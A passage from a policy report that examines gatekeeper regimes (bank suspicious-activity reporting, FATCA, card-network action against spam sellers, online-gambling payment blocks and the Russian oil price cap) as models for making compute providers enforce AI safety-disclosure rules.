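Some smaller services have responded to investigations by blocking UK visitors, and Ofcom closed several cases against file-sharing sites after they did so. This reduced UK users' exposure to the sites, but the sites did not have to explain how they managed their risks. DeepSeek had similarly made its app unavailable in the Italian app stores, but it left its website open.

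An AI law could use the British procedure with different suppliers. The act lets a court cut off services that directly or indirectly facilitate the offending service, a very broad definition that could plausibly include the company that rents out the chips a chatbot runs on. An order against one or two companies could then deprive an AI developer of its computing power in Britain, although a British court would find it harder to enforce an order against a cloud company with no business in the country.

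The court's test would need to change, however, because Ofcom must connect an order to harm to people in the UK, and a missing safety report does not harm anyone directly. A disclosure law would have to make a developer's persistent refusal to file sufficient grounds for an order, perhaps only for models above a compute threshold, and let the judge decide whether the order is proportionate.

Users could still get round a block. When British websites introduced strict age checks in July 2025, VPN apps quickly topped the country's download charts. Blocking a foreign chatbot would probably lead people who use it at home to turn to VPNs too. A block would work better against sales to businesses, because a bank or a hospital is unlikely to buy an AI service that its staff can reach only by disguising their location.

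## Banks that must identify and report their customers

American banks have done part of the government's investigating for more than fifty years, whereas Ofcom and the Berlin commissioner had to investigate a service themselves before they could ask anyone else to act against it. Egan and Heim modelled their scheme for cloud providers on the banks' duties, and the Commerce Department borrowed several of those duties for its 2024 proposal.

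### From the account form to the secret report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws, an American bank has to:

1. identify each customer before opening an account and, if the customer is a company, identify anyone who owns at least 25% of it and one person who controls it;
2. watch transactions, usually with software that picks out unusual ones for the staff to examine;
3. file a suspicious activity report, generally within 30 days, with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the Treasury;
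4. keep the report secret from the customer.

The law protects the bank from lawsuits over what it reports, and the bank may keep the account open afterwards. Keeping the report secret stops a suspect from moving the money before investigators arrive, but it also prevents a wrongly reported customer from correcting the record.

Banks also report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious. Criminals know the threshold and split large deposits into smaller ones. According to the economist Előd Takáts in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the United States introduced suspicious activity reports in 1996 to deal with this, and left "suspicious" vague so that nobody could plan around it.

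A duty to report every very large computing cluster would work like the rule that banks must report large cash transactions. It would require little judgement, and the reports would not need to be kept secret from customers, who know the size of their own orders. But customers could split their orders to avoid being reported.

### How investigators use the reports

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports on cash transactions.

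The share of suspicious activity reports that anyone follows up is harder to establish. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them. They had filed about 640,000 reports in a year, and at the median bank 4% led to an inquiry from law enforcement. That figure probably understates how often investigators use the reports, because they can read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

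FinCEN also lists five FBI programmes, covering areas such as complex financial crime, terrorism and corruption. About 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4%, named somebody under investigation in those programmes. Other agencies use the reports too, so the share naming somebody under investigation by any agency is higher.

Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, seem to use the reports mainly to look up people they already suspect. In 2025, 88.6% of the cases they opened had at least one bank filing about the main suspect, but only 11.7% of cases began with one. A similar archive would help a regulator that already knows an AI developer's name find out where the developer trains its models.

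FinCEN can also send banks the names of people suspected of terrorism or money laundering and ask whether they have accounts. In 2025 it sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 suspects to nearly 14,000 institutions and received 64,259 positive answers. An AI regulator could similarly ask every large compute provider whether a developer that ignores its letters is a customer. This would cost the providers very little, and they wouldn't have to decide who was suspicious. Banks may also share information with each other about possible laundering. A similar arrangement would help cloud providers recognise a training run that a customer had split among them.

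The banks' work is expensive. The 19 banks in the 2018 survey together spent about $2.4 billion a year on it and employed some 14,000 people to do it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, studied 11 banks of different sizes and estimated that each had direct costs of between $14,000 and $21 million in 2018. These costs were about 2% of spending at the smallest banks and below 1% at the largest.

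It is much less clear how much criminal money the system stops. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities had seized or frozen less than 1% of it, probably around 0.2%. Both numbers are rough because laundering is hidden, and neither measures deterrence. Takáts cites estimates that professional launderers charge 5% to 15% of the sum, so the controls may work partly by making crime less profitable. Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2021), in *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers*, note that the global regime has achieved broad compliance among more than 180 member countries, but that its effect on outcomes is in question.

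Banks meet Kraakman's first two conditions, since ordinary penalties don't stop money laundering and banks earn fees on dirty money as well as clean. They do worse on detection, because a drug dealer's transfer can look just like a restaurant's, and on prevention, because the dealer can try another bank or use cash. Detection is easier for a compute provider, which is looking for a few very large customers.

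### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

A bank can file reports for years and still leave most of its transactions unmonitored. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain proper controls and to conspiring to launder money. According to the Justice Department, its automatic monitoring excluded all domestic electronic transfers between banks through the main clearing system, most cheques and many other transactions. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored as a result. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and five employees helped one of them.

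*Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks Anti Money* (2024), a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, quotes the authorities' finding that the gap dated from at least 2008. Prosecutors said TD's executives had refused to increase the compliance budget even as profits rose.

TD agreed to pay about $3 billion, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN. Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) reports that the bank also had to accept an outside monitor and a $434 billion limit on the assets of its American banks. The limit may have hurt TD more than the fine because it stopped the bank from growing.

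Supervisors took a long time to act because they relied heavily on TD's description of its own monitoring. An AI regulator could check a cloud provider more easily because it could compare the provider's account with a known total of chips, while banks have no comparable total for dirty money. If sales records showed that the provider had bought 100,000 chips, the regulator could ask who used them and would see if a large number were unaccounted for.

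Employees are another source of information. Spagnolo and Nyreröd assess a scheme that would reward people who tell the authorities about serious failures inside banks. FinCEN evaluated 198 new whistleblower tips and referrals in 2025, before it had finished the rules for paying rewards.

### Why higher fines can make reports useless

The obvious response to a case like TD's is to raise the fines. Takáts's model, which a law and economics journal published in 2011, explains how this can backfire even with an honest bank. It has a bank, a government and a single transaction, and proceeds as follows:

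1. The transaction is either laundering or legal, and the bank can't tell for certain which.
2. If the bank pays to monitor it, the bank receives a high or low signal of suspicion, which is usually right but sometimes wrong.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it a little. The report can't convey exactly how suspicious the bank is.
4. The government decides how hard to investigate, knowing only whether the bank has filed a report.
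5. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting a legal transaction.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 10,000 transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is high for 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 of the legal ones. If the bank reports only these 1,080 transactions, one report in 12 concerns laundering. Of the 8,920 transactions it does not report, one in 892 is laundering.

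When the signal is low, the bank compares the cost of a report with the fine it can expect if it files nothing. It will report even this apparently harmless transaction if

β₀ × I₀ × F > c

where β₀ is the chance that a transaction with a low signal is laundering (1 in 892 here), I₀ the chance that the government discovers the truth about an unreported transaction, F the fine and c the cost of filing. However small the first two numbers are, a large enough fine makes the left side bigger.

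Now assume that a report costs $100 and monitoring costs $5 per transaction. Assume also that investigating is worthwhile enough for the government to establish the truth about half of the 1,080 reported transactions. The model then gives these outcomes:

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Launderings prosecuted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $29,000 | Doesn't monitor, and reports nothing | 6 |
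| About $261,000 to $13.3 million | Monitors, and reports only transactions with a high signal | 45 |
| Above $13.3 million | Monitors, and reports everything | 6 |

For fines between the first two rows, the model has no outcome in which both sides settle on a single course of action.

In every row, the government learns the truth about 600 of the 10,000 transactions. Nearly all of those 600 come from the suspicious group when the bank reports selectively, but when it reports everything, the government can do no better than choosing at random, and 600 random transactions contain only six cases of laundering. An excessive fine is worse than none because the bank also pays for monitoring and 10,000 useless reports.

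Takáts concludes that fines for failing to report a crime should be lower when the crime is more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes harder, so it is more likely to discover a case that the bank missed, and the same fine then puts more pressure on the bank. He suggests lower fines, charging banks a fee for each report, or temporarily exempting banks that report well from fines. The fee would discourage pointless reports, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole.

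His evidence comes from the United States, where FinCEN's fines for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' yearly filings grew about twice as fast after 2001 as before, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not a transaction was suspicious. This evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it, since investigators may have brought fewer laundering cases after 2001 because they had moved to counterterrorism.

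Research from Italy suggests that stricter supervision can lead banks to report more suspicious transactions, and that the additional reports aren't only low-quality ones. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data from the authorities to compare banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some action. An inspector can check whether a bank looks for suspicious transactions properly, whereas a fine for a missed case punishes the bank for the result.

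Senator Romney's bill, S.5616, combined heavy fines with a vague test for risky customers, so providers would have tended to flag too many customers as risky. A duty to report every customer above a set number of chip-hours would avoid this problem, because providers would not have to judge who was risky.

### Banks that drop customers and countries

A bank can also avoid fines by refusing whole groups of customers, which the industry calls de-risking. Checking a small money-transfer company carefully can cost the bank more than the account brings in, so closing the account is rational even if the company is honest.

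The effect is easiest to see among correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks to let them make international payments. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. Banks withdrew more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money. Anti-laundering law was only one cause of the decline, as low profits and other banking rules also contributed.

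A bank can do considerable harm when it drops customers. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of companies that, by press estimates, carried most of the money that Somalis in the United States sent home. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported difficulties with banks. They reported delays and higher fees more often than closed accounts.

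In states that allow cannabis sales, American banks file reports on clients who sell it and drop some of them. The banks have to file these reports because cannabis remains illegal under federal law. According to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules*, about 80% of the reports merely record that a client is in the business, and about 13% record that the bank has ended the relationship.

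Pushing customers out doesn't necessarily stop money laundering. Research co-authored by the economist Alessandro Peri examines how international rules against laundering in one part of the world can cause it to take hold elsewhere (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026).

Cloud providers could afford to investigate their largest customers, but if the spending threshold were low, they might turn away customers just above it. For example, a provider that had to investigate everyone who spent $1 million might stop taking orders of that size from countries whose company registers it couldn't read.

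### A 30% levy on foreign banks

The banks in these cases mostly report to authorities in their own country. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in March 2010, is closer to what an AI regulator needs because it made institutions abroad send information to the United States.

Americans owe US tax on income anywhere in the world, and some had hidden money in foreign banks. The IRS could not easily punish a bank in Zurich. But the bank and its clients owned American shares and bonds, and American companies and financial firms paid them dividends and interest. Congress used those payments:

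1. The foreign bank registers with the IRS and receives an identification number, which appears on a public list.
2. It looks for American account holders and reports their names, tax numbers, balances and income each year, generally for accounts above $50,000.
3. Before paying American dividends or interest to a foreign bank, the payer checks the bank's status. If the bank is not taking part, the payer must withhold 30% and send it to the IRS.
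4. Payments to customers who refuse to give a participating bank the necessary information can also be subject to the 30% levy.

A foreign bank that received $30 million a year in American dividends and interest would lose $9 million a year by staying out. The act also applied the levy to the proceeds of selling American securities, so selling $1 billion of shares would have cost $300 million. The Treasury proposed dropping the levy on sales in 2018, before it took effect, but by then banks had already joined because of the threat.

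Many countries' privacy laws forbade their banks to send such data to a foreign tax authority, so the Treasury negotiated agreements with those countries' governments. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, describes two models in *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance* (2022). Under Model 1, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the information on. Under Model 2, they report directly to the IRS, with their government's agreement. By June 2020, there were 99 Model 1 agreements and 14 Model 2 agreements.

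Nearly 380,000 foreign institutions had registered by March 2021. Only a quarter had filed a report on an account, though many of the others had no American customers to report. American payers withheld over $4 billion under the levy from non-participating institutions for the years 2014 to 2022, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026).

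Some banks stopped serving Americans. The National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, says many did so because of the potential fines and compliance costs. This was another example of de-risking, and it affected law-abiding Americans living abroad as well as tax evaders.

### What happened to the hidden money and the data

FATCA's effect on evasion is hard to measure because nobody knows how much money Americans hid. *Transparency and Tax Evasion* (De Simone, Lester and Markle, 2020) looked for signs of "round-tripping", in which Americans move money to a tax haven and invest it back in the United States as if they were foreigners. It compared investment from havens with investment from other countries, before and after FATCA. Investment in American shares from havens fell by an average of between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion. Investment from financial accounts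 in havens to all destinations fell by between $56.6 billion and $78.0 billion.

This is good evidence that FATCA changed behaviour, provided that non-American investors had no reason of their own to leave the havens at the same time. It isn't evidence that the owners paid their taxes. De Simone and colleagues also found more investment in homes and art, which foreign banks don't have to report, and more Americans giving up their citizenship. In Kraakman's terms, FATCA made detection much easier but didn't fully prevent evasion, because evaders could move their money into other assets.

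The IRS then made little use of what the banks sent. TIGTA found in 2022 that only 44% of the banks' reports for 2016 to 2019 contained a valid taxpayer number. Without that number, the IRS has great difficulty matching a report to a tax return. It had also relaxed the requirement to provide the number for banks in Model 1 countries, which supplied 87% of the reports.

In the 2026 audit, TIGTA looked at the people with the largest balances. The IRS had identified 405 taxpayers who seemed not to have declared their foreign accounts. It examined 12 of them, and five had to pay a total of $39.7 million in tax and $80,000 in penalties. It sent 241 others letters, most of which did not require an answer, and fined none of them for failing to file. The 405 taxpayers supposedly held $6.2 trillion, but three entries made up nearly $6 trillion of that, which suggests gross errors in the data.

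By 2024 the IRS had spent almost $683 million on FATCA. Congress's tax experts had expected the law to raise $8.7 billion in its first decade, but TIGTA, the Treasury inspector that oversees the IRS, says the agency does not measure how much it has actually raised. The IRS answered that FATCA is a source of data for all its work. Bloomberg Government's *Watchdog Slams IRS Effort on Foreign-Asset Reporting Scofflaws* quotes the agency as saying that TIGTA "fails to consider fundamental aspects" of how it enforces the law. The IRS may be right that other departments use the data, but its officials couldn't give TIGTA any figures to show it.

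### Whether chips and cloud services give the same power

FATCA put strong pressure on banks mainly because a large bank can hardly do without American securities. The American market is the biggest and most easily traded in the world, and the bank's clients expect to own securities from it. Advanced chips are almost as hard to replace, since a data centre that can't buy from Nvidia has few good alternatives. Rented computing is much easier to replace, because a developer can choose among providers in dozens of countries.

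American clients were also a small part of the foreign banks' business, so most banks could report or drop them without much loss. A data centre operator that has rented 30,000 chips to one developer may depend on that customer for most of its income. It would resist a reporting duty much harder, unless it would lose even more by being cut off from its supply of chips.

Dividends and interest arrive every year, so the levy remained a threat. Cloud customers also keep paying rent, but a chip is sold only once, so the United States could threaten a data centre only with the loss of its next order, as it does under the 2026 remote-access rule.

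FATCA also charged for non-compliance instead of forbidding business, which made disastrous mistakes less likely. Congress could likewise require compute providers to collect a 30% surcharge from any very large AI customer not on an official list of filers. On a $140 million training run, the surcharge would be $42 million, far more than a safety framework costs to write. A state-backed developer might pay, but a commercial one would probably file. Foreign data centres could collect the surcharge as a condition of buying American chips, and agreements with their governments could deal with privacy law, as they did for banks.

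The information would be useful only if the regulator could match it to a developer. FATCA's missing taxpayer numbers are a reason to give each frontier developer an identification number when it files and to require cloud providers to include it in every report. A report without a number would then identify a customer that might not have filed. The IRS received about 8 million account reports a year and could not follow up on 405 names. An AI regulator would probably have fewer than 100 customers to look into, but it would still need staff to write to them and the power to act if they didn't reply.

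## Payment networks and ship insurers that withdraw service

Banks may keep serving customers they report as suspicious, but card networks and ship insurers have had to refuse service altogether, with very uneven results. Closing card accounts wrecked the online trade in counterfeit software within weeks, whereas the threat of losing Western insurance led Russia to assemble its own fleet of oil tankers.

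### Following spam to the bank

In 2010 a spam email for cheap Viagra relied on a long chain of suppliers. Somebody rented out hacked computers to send it, a registrar sold the website's domain name, a hosting company ran the site, a bank collected the card payment, and a supplier in India posted the pills. In 2011 Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories*, tried to find out which of these suppliers a spammer would struggle most to replace. They worked backwards from the spam:

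1. They gathered nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010.
2. Their software visited the domains behind more than 98% of those links and grouped similar pages together. This revealed 45 sales organisations offering drugs, replica luxury goods or pirated software through about 69,000 domains.
3. They tried to buy something 120 times, using a new prepaid Visa card for each order. Banks authorised 76 of the payments.
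4. The company that issued the cards could see which bank had asked for each payment, so the researchers learned where the seller kept its account.

The test purchases involved only 13 banks. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. This figure measures spam rather than sales, and it assumes that each organisation used the same bank for all its websites. The test purchases supported that assumption with only two small exceptions.

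Other parts of the chain were concentrated too, but the spammers could replace them cheaply.

| Supplier | Largest single share found | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | Almost 40% of domains, at one Russian company | Under $1 per name in bulk |
| Web host | Just over 10% of web servers, at one Romanian company | From about $30 a month for a host that ignores complaints |
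| Seller's bank | Over 60%, at one bank in Azerbaijan | Set-up fees and a wait of days or weeks |

Banks also commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's takings for three to six months to cover refunds and fines (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, *Priceless*, 2012). A seller taking $2 million a month would have $1.2 million at stake after six months, and could lose it all if the bank closed the account over a crime.

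Visa and Mastercard had power over these banks because no other network reached most Western shoppers. Their contracts forbid merchants to sell anything illegal in the buyer's country, according to Krebs on Security (2012). When somebody complains, the network warns the merchant's bank, which can contest the complaint or stop the sales. A bank that does neither faces rising fines. The card networks act like Van Loo's enforcer-firms because a bank in Baku can replace a merchant more easily than it can replace Visa.

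### What happened when the accounts closed

The 2011 study could only predict that closing accounts would work. Brand owners and card networks then began doing it, and McCoy and colleagues followed 40 drug and software sellers for two years. The researchers attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained records of about 170 complaints against the sellers' accounts. Whenever a seller stopped using an account, the researchers checked what happened to the next purchase.

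| Next purchase after an account fell out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Sellers usually lost their bank after a complaint but seldom went out of business. The drug sellers were no more likely to disappear after a complaint than without one. For software sellers, purchases stopped for good after six of the 16 accounts with complaints, compared with eight of the 44 without. These numbers are small, and the brand owners didn't choose their targets at random.

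The better evidence comes from the sellers. Slides by Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, date the start of Microsoft's complaints to November 2011. That month, software sellers told their advertisers that banks had frozen the sellers' accounts, and one announced that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all such programmes had shut. A Latvian bank that several sellers used also collapsed that month for unrelated reasons, which may have made the campaign look a little more effective than it was.

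McCoy and colleagues attribute the success to persistence. The complaints covered every known software seller, and each new account drew another complaint, so even banks that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to take these clients. Two sellers kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products, but they continued to pirate other companies' software. Only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse, and the other owners hadn't organised themselves.

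Drug sellers had more money and adapted. Some demanded a phone call, a driving licence or a prescription before taking an order, to catch investigators making test purchases. This drove away real customers too, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Others gave their bank a false description of the business. In 2010 close to 90% of drug sales carried the correct merchant code, but by mid-2012 about 70% carried a wrong one, such as the code for groceries or cosmetics. One software seller put its payments through a Spanish car rental agency.

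By 2016 rogue payment companies were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers, according to a talk by McCoy (2016). Payment networks relied on test purchases for evidence, so sellers could undermine enforcement by refusing to sell to these buyers.

McCoy and colleagues saw software sellers try other means of payment, PayPal and Bitcoin, with little success. Sellers who switch to a cryptocurrency, which they can do in a day, still can't make their customers learn to use it. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studied the leaked customer database of vDOS, which took websites offline for paying customers. After vDOS lost access to PayPal and turned to Bitcoin, customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to follow.

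These interventions met Kraakman's four conditions unusually well when somebody pursued every seller. The sellers were beyond the reach of most courts, their banks profited from them, a small purchase exposed the breach, and a replacement bank was hard to find. A regulator could similarly buy a month's subscription to a foreign chatbot and trace the bank that received the money. The regulator might not need a new law, because once the RAISE Act's filing rule takes effect in January 2027, selling an undisclosed model to New Yorkers could breach the card networks' rules. The networks might answer that their rules concern what is illegal in a country, not in one state.

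Card payments matter much less to some AI developers than they did to the drug sellers. A developer that invoices companies by bank transfer, gives its chatbot away or relies on state funding could keep operating if it lost Visa and Mastercard.

### The gambling payments that banks had to block

Congress made refusing certain payments a legal duty in the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006. Many online casinos and poker rooms were based in places such as Gibraltar and Antigua, where American prosecutors had trouble reaching them. The act forbids gambling businesses from knowingly accepting payments for unlawful online bets. It also requires American payment firms to adopt reasonable procedures for blocking those payments, but does not punish them for each payment they miss. Nelson Mullins (2025) lists banks, credit unions and payment processors among the firms that must still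 comply.

What a firm has to do depends on what it can see. eCFR's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling (Regulation GG)* (2008) sets out model procedures for each type of payment:

- For card payments, the merchant's bank attaches a code for the type of business, and the network or the customer's bank declines those coded as gambling. The network tests whether merchants use the right codes and looks for suspicious volumes of payments.
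- For most other payments, the bank that opens an account for a business assesses the risk that it offers online gambling. If the bank can't rule this out, the customer must certify that it doesn't or prove that it may. A gambling business needs a licence or a reasoned legal opinion, and an outside certificate that its systems keep it within the law, including by checking players' age and location.
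- For transfers that Americans send abroad from their bank accounts, the sender's bank has no duty to check.

When the regulators adopted the rule, they explained that they had made the last exemption because customers might lie if a bank asked what each transfer was for, and the bank generally couldn't find out (Federal Register's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2008)). They also exempted money-transfer firms whose customers must come to an office, because a casino could hardly collect bets that way. This cut the number of such firms under the rule from an estimated 253,208 to 16. An AI law could similarly exempt compute providers too small to host a frontier training run.

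About 35 commenters, including banks, asked the regulators for an official list of illegal gambling businesses. The regulators refused because each entry would have required them to interpret gambling laws that other authorities enforce. A listed business could also quickly change its name or have payments sent to someone else, and the machines that clear cheques don't read the payee's name.

A list of AI developers that have filed their disclosures avoids most of these problems. The regulator would record only filings it received itself, and a developer couldn't evade the list by changing its name, because the new name wouldn't be on it. The gambling rule's licence requirement similarly puts the burden of proof on the customer, who has to show that it is legal, instead of on the bank.

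### Who left the American gambling market

The act split the industry before banks had to start blocking payments. PartyGaming, 888 and Sportingbet, whose shares traded in London, stopped taking American bets in October 2006. PartyGaming had earned most of its revenue in the United States, and its share price fell by more than half in a day. These companies had directors who wanted to travel and shareholders who could sell, so the threat of prosecution probably influenced them more than the prospect of blocked payments.

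Privately owned rivals stayed and took over much of the market. In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker. According to the indictment, the companies had disguised players' deposits as payments to fake online shops selling goods such as jewellery and golf balls. When banks began to notice, some of the companies allegedly persuaded small, struggling banks to handle the money in return for fees and investment. In 2012 PokerStars agreed to forfeit $547 million to the government and to repay Full Tilt's foreign players, without admitting wrongdoing.

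These companies kept operating for more than four years after the act passed. The gatekeepers made their business harder, but direct enforcement ended it. The act does poorly on Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers reliably prevent misconduct, mainly because most online casinos that took cards used banks outside the United States. The American bank that issued a player's card could block a payment only if the foreign bank had labelled the payment honestly.

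### Lawful bets that banks refused

Congress foresaw that banks might block too many payments. The act's text on GovInfo directs regulators to ensure that their rules don't block payments for certain types of lawful gambling, such as bets made entirely within a state that permits them. But banks could still choose to refuse these payments. A bank that blocks a payment it reasonably believes to be illegal is not liable to anyone for doing so.

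After licensed online gambling began in New Jersey in November 2013, banks refused a large share of deposits to the state's licensed sites. They approved 73% of attempted payments on one of the two main card networks and 44% on the other. The Associated Press (2014) reports the higher figure for MasterCard, whereas GGB News' *New Jersey Reports on One Year of Online Gaming* reports it for Visa. American Express and Discover approved none.

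Banks declined payments to licensed gambling sites partly because the card code identified online gambling without showing whether the site had a licence. New Jersey hoped that a new code for government-licensed casinos would help, but banks could still decline those payments (GGB News' *New Online Gambling Credit Card Code Could Help New Jersey*). A cloud provider facing fines for serving undisclosed models would have similar reasons to refuse a lawful customer, unless the regulator gave it a quick way to tell lawful customers from unlawful ones.

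### Civitai loses its card processor

Payment firms can put pressure on an AI company without any legal duty to do so. Civitai, an American website, lets users share image-generating models and pay to make pictures with them. Many of the models produce pornography, and some imitated real people. In May 2025 the site announced that its card processor would soon stop serving it. Civitai said the processor was unwilling to support a platform with AI-generated explicit content, even if the content was legal.

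Civitai had already tightened its rules on extreme sexual material that spring, partly to satisfy payment companies. Around the time of the cut-off, it banned models and images that depicted real people, citing new laws and its payment partners. It stayed online and looked for other ways to accept payment, including cryptocurrency.

The Civitai case shows that a payment firm can get a model host to change what it allows within weeks, but also that leaving the decision to a private company is risky. No regulator had accused Civitai of a specific breach, and the site could appeal only to the processor. When a British court orders payment firms to drop a website, a judge at least has to consider whether the order is proportionate. A processor that cares about its reputation also has little reason to look for missing safety reports, because they won't embarrass it the way explicit pictures can.

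### An attestation for each cargo of Russian oil

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia wanted to reduce Russia's oil income without cutting supply so much that prices soared. From 5 December 2022, their companies could ship, insure or finance Russian crude for other countries only if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. Price limits on diesel and other refined products followed in February 2023.

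The allies chose shipping services because they dominated that industry. The 12 insurers in the International Group of P&I Clubs, most of them based in Europe, cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going ships by tonnage against liabilities such as oil spills. Ports and canals commonly require this type of insurance.

But an insurer covers a tanker, usually for a year, and has no part in negotiating the price of its cargo. The rules therefore passed the information along a chain:

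1. The trader who bought the oil knew the price, and had to keep invoices or contracts to prove it.
2. Companies that could sometimes see the price, such as banks financing the cargo, had to ask for those documents where practicable and could otherwise accept an attestation, a signed statement that the price was within the cap.
3. Companies that normally couldn't see it, such as insurers, relied on an attestation from their customer.

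A company that collected the attestation in good faith was legally protected if it turned out to be false. This allowed legitimate trade to continue but gave the insurer little reason to question the attestations it received.

Sellers could also comply with the price cap on paper while charging more. A trader might invoice the oil at $59 and add an inflated $20 for freight and insurance, some of which went to a related company. In December 2023 the allies tightened the rules, requiring service providers to obtain an attestation each time a ship loaded Russian oil and companies further up the chain to itemise freight and other costs on request. But the insurers still had no independent source for the price. Their association told a British parliamentary committee in 2024 that the cap looked increasingly unenforceable.

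Governments were slow to punish violations. In October 2023 the United States imposed its first sanctions under the price cap, on the owners of two tankers that had used American services while carrying Russian oil, one cargo priced above $75 a barrel and the other above $80. By then the cap had been in force for ten months, and Russian crude had been selling above the $60 limit since the summer.

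### The fleet outside Western insurance

Russia and its traders responded by buying old tankers, registering them in countries that didn't apply the cap and insuring them elsewhere or not at all. The International Group estimated in 2024 that about 800 tankers had left its members because of the cap. The Kyiv School of Economics put the cost of assembling this "shadow fleet" at around $10 billion.

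That is a great deal of money, but Russia exports roughly 3.5 million barrels of crude a day by sea. If its own fleet let it earn just $10 more on each barrel, the extra income would be

3.5 million × $10 × 365 ≈ $12.8 billion a year

so the ships would pay for themselves in under ten months, before running costs.

By mid-2024, tankers outside Western ownership and insurance carried about four-fifths of Russia's seaborne crude, according to the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a Finnish research group. Their share fell in 2025. Russian crude often sold for less than $60 a barrel that year, so Greek and other Western shipowners could legally carry it again. The share therefore depends on the oil price as well as on the success of evasion.

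The cap also removed many of these ships from the oversight of careful insurers. Norway's financial supervisor found that a company called Ro Marine had been issuing insurance certificates without a licence, and journalists traced some of them to tankers carrying Russian oil. A coastal state that inspects such a certificate may discover that nobody will pay only after a spill. In December 2024 Britain, Denmark and several other northern European countries agreed to ask passing tankers for proof of insurance, which at least lets officials check with the insurer.

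Governments have since shifted towards sanctioning individual ships. The United States sanctioned more than 180 vessels in January 2025, and the EU had listed nearly 600 by the end of that year. A port or a buyer can check a ship's registration number against a list far more easily than it can check a price. In September 2025 the EU and Britain also lowered their price cap to $47.60, and the EU began adjusting its cap to stay 15% below the average market price, which took it to $44.10 in February 2026. The United States kept its cap at $60.

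That same month the European Commission proposed replacing the cap with a complete ban on maritime services for Russian crude. A ban would make price attestations unnecessary, because insurers would only need to know where the oil came from. It would also give Russia a reason to move its remaining cargoes to the other fleet.

Judged by Kraakman's conditions, the cap was effective at preventing violations at first, because few tankers could sail without Western insurance. It became less effective as the fleet grew, and detection was poor from the start.

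### What the substitute costs and what the gatekeeper can verify

The cost of a substitute matters mainly relative to how much the wrongdoer earns from it, and for how long. A software pirate that found a new bank could lose it after one more test purchase, but a tanker can carry Russian oil for years, whatever Western insurers do next. For an AI developer, renting from a provider not bound by the duty is like finding a new bank if chip suppliers can soon make that provider comply. Buying a cluster or building a domestic chip industry is more like buying the tanker. A gatekeeper duty therefore works best when it takes effect quickly across many suppliers, before its targets have invested in alternatives.

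The successful gatekeepers also relied on evidence that they or an investigator could obtain directly. A test purchase identified the seller's bank, regardless of what the seller had told the bank. A ship insurer, by contrast, had only a signed statement from a customer who might have copied the figure in it from someone else. A cloud provider can count chips or check an official list itself, but it has to rely on the customer to report revenue.

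American banks were legally protected when they refused a gambling payment, so they turned away even licensed casinos. Ship insurers, by contrast, had little reason to question an attestation, because holding one protected them. An AI law could protect a provider that checks the official list and acts on the result, whether it serves or refuses the customer.

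## Auditors and underwriters paid by the companies they check

Auditors and underwriters, like the ship insurers, have to check their own customers. An underwriter is a bank that sells a company's new shares to the public. The company chooses and pays both its underwriter and its auditor. A cloud provider required to check AI developers would also be checking its customers, and in some cases companies it partly owns.

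### When an auditor must report its client

The closest existing law to a reporting duty for AI suppliers may be Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995. It applies to the auditors of public companies and works in stages:

1. If the auditor learns that the company may have broken the law, it must work out how likely that is and what the breach would mean for the accounts.
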